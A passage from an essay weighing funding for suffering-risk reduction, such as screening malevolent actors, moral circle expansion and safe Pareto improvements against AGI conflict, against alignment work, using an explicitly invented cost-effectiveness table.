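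People can also be spiteful or sadistic, and a cruel person in control of a powerful AI could cause great suffering even if the AI were perfectly intent-aligned. Althaus and Baumann have argued for research on how to recognise malevolent people and keep them out of positions of power. This might prevent some threats from being made. Such screening would be difficult to do fairly, since the people who control the tests could use them against rivals.

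Baumann and Magnus Vinding, who founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, favour broader social and political work. They argue that it is very hard to predict which s-risks will arise, so it makes sense to pursue improvements that would help with many of them, such as better political institutions, less polarisation and a larger community of people who take suffering seriously. Baumann is familiar with the alternative, since he helped to develop the idea of surrogate goals and is a trustee of CLR.

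One part of the broader work is *moral circle expansion*, persuading people to extend moral concern to more beings, such as animals and any digital minds that can suffer. If it succeeded, fewer people would tolerate an economy built on suffering, whether or not anyone made threats. Its effect on threats is less clear, because fewer agents would be willing to harm animals or digital minds, but more would care enough about them to give in to a threat to harm them. Partial success might therefore increase this kind of extortion, which would make threat-resistance work more useful.

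The main weakness of broad work is that its effects are hard to detect. Many people and institutions already shape politics and moral attitudes, so a small group might have more influence over a neglected technical decision, but broad work is more useful if that decision never arises.

Some of CLR's own researchers have developed an argument that counts against all these options. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which Clifton and DiGiovanni wrote with two colleagues, defends the intuition that people should set aside consequences when they have no idea which choice would make them better. Suppose a donor can fund SPI research or treat sick people today, and can't tell which would be better for the distant future. If the donor sets the distant future aside, treating the sick is clearly better. The paper concludes that this way of choosing favours helping people in the near term. The main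 objection is that it can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Someone who believes that preventing lock-out has a predictable benefit can also reject the premise that the donor can't tell which option is better for the distant future.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Bob's three-part calculation about the consultant also works for a donor choosing whether to spend a sum on threat-resistance work or alignment work. The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

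| Assumption or result | Threat-resistance work | Alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, as a share of the future's value | 1% | 10% |
| Share of the loss that the money would avert | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that successors or others would avert it anyway | 90% | 50% |
| Gain, in millionths of the future's value | 1 | 5 |

The money averts a larger share of the loss from threats than of the loss from misalignment, because fewer people work on threats and each extra researcher makes more difference. On these figures, spending on alignment is still five times as valuable as spending on threats.

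If the chance that successors would solve the problem anyway were 50% instead of 90%, threat-resistance work would gain 5 millionths, the same as alignment work. A donor who expects successors to arrive too late to prevent lock-out might well use the lower figure. A donor who keeps the 90% but gives the suffering caused by threats ten times the moral weight would get 10 millionths from threat-resistance work, twice as much as from alignment work. Reasonable people disagree by at least this much about both the probability and the moral weight.

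Side effects could matter just as much. The expected loss from misalignment is 10% of the future's value, so if threat-resistance work accidentally increased that loss by one part in 100,000, the harm would be one millionth of the future's value. That would cancel the whole benefit in the table. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so people have to judge from each project's design whether it is likely to make alignment harder. A theoretical study of bargaining seems much less likely to do so than a new exception to the rules that govern a deployed model.

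### What advocates ask for

In its 2022 posts, CLR asked for some portion of the AI safety portfolio to go to reducing conflict between AGIs, but didn't say how much. To justify a small portion, advocates need only show that the first few researchers on a neglected problem do about as much good as a few more would elsewhere. The argument for deferral applies strongly to this request, because the work includes theory that AI assistants could soon produce quickly. Doubts about the probability of astronomical threats matter too, but a portfolio can include work on some unlikely risks.

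The 2026 request that AI companies keep safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) available where this takes few resources would cost hardly any research money. The objection that the decision can be left to successors is weak here, because the request is meant to leave them free to choose. Even if the chance of a catastrophic conflict is only one in 1,000, that doesn't weaken the case much, provided the precaution really does take few resources.

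The more serious difficulty is that CLR hasn't yet worked out everything it would like companies to do. A company can easily agree not to give its AI irrevocable orders to enforce its demands whatever happens, but it would be less wise to accept a new, untested exception to its rules on self-modification. Side effects matter more when CLR asks companies to change their models than when it asks for research funding, because a mistake in a widely used model would affect far more people than a mistake in a paper. CLR also needs the attention of safety staff who have urgent problems of their own, and a list of concrete scenarios in which SPIs would help might attract more of it than another theorem. A researcher who has long thought about SPIs suggested such a list in response to the agenda, and admitted to always choosing other research because they had no good way to make progress on SPIs.

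Giving this work a large share of alignment funding would be much harder to justify. The forum post on "AI hell" comes closest to proposing this, since it ranks work on s-risks from AI above alignment, but neither CLR's agenda nor its fundraising appeal does so. Every objection applies to such a proposal, including the moral disagreement, because it would take money from work that many people consider more important.

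Diminishing returns make it harder still. Suppose that each doubling of a field brings the same benefit, so that an extra pound is worth half as much once the field has doubled. In the invented example, a donor who gives suffering ten times the weight starts out valuing extra threat-resistance work twice as highly as extra alignment work. That donor should stop expanding threat-resistance work once it has doubled. If CLR's work on SPIs costs between £250,000 and £500,000 a year, doubling it would add about the same amount again. Even a donor who gives suffering 100 times the weight would stop at 20 times the present size, or £5 million to £10 million a year, and the field would have to find people able to do the research before it could grow that much.
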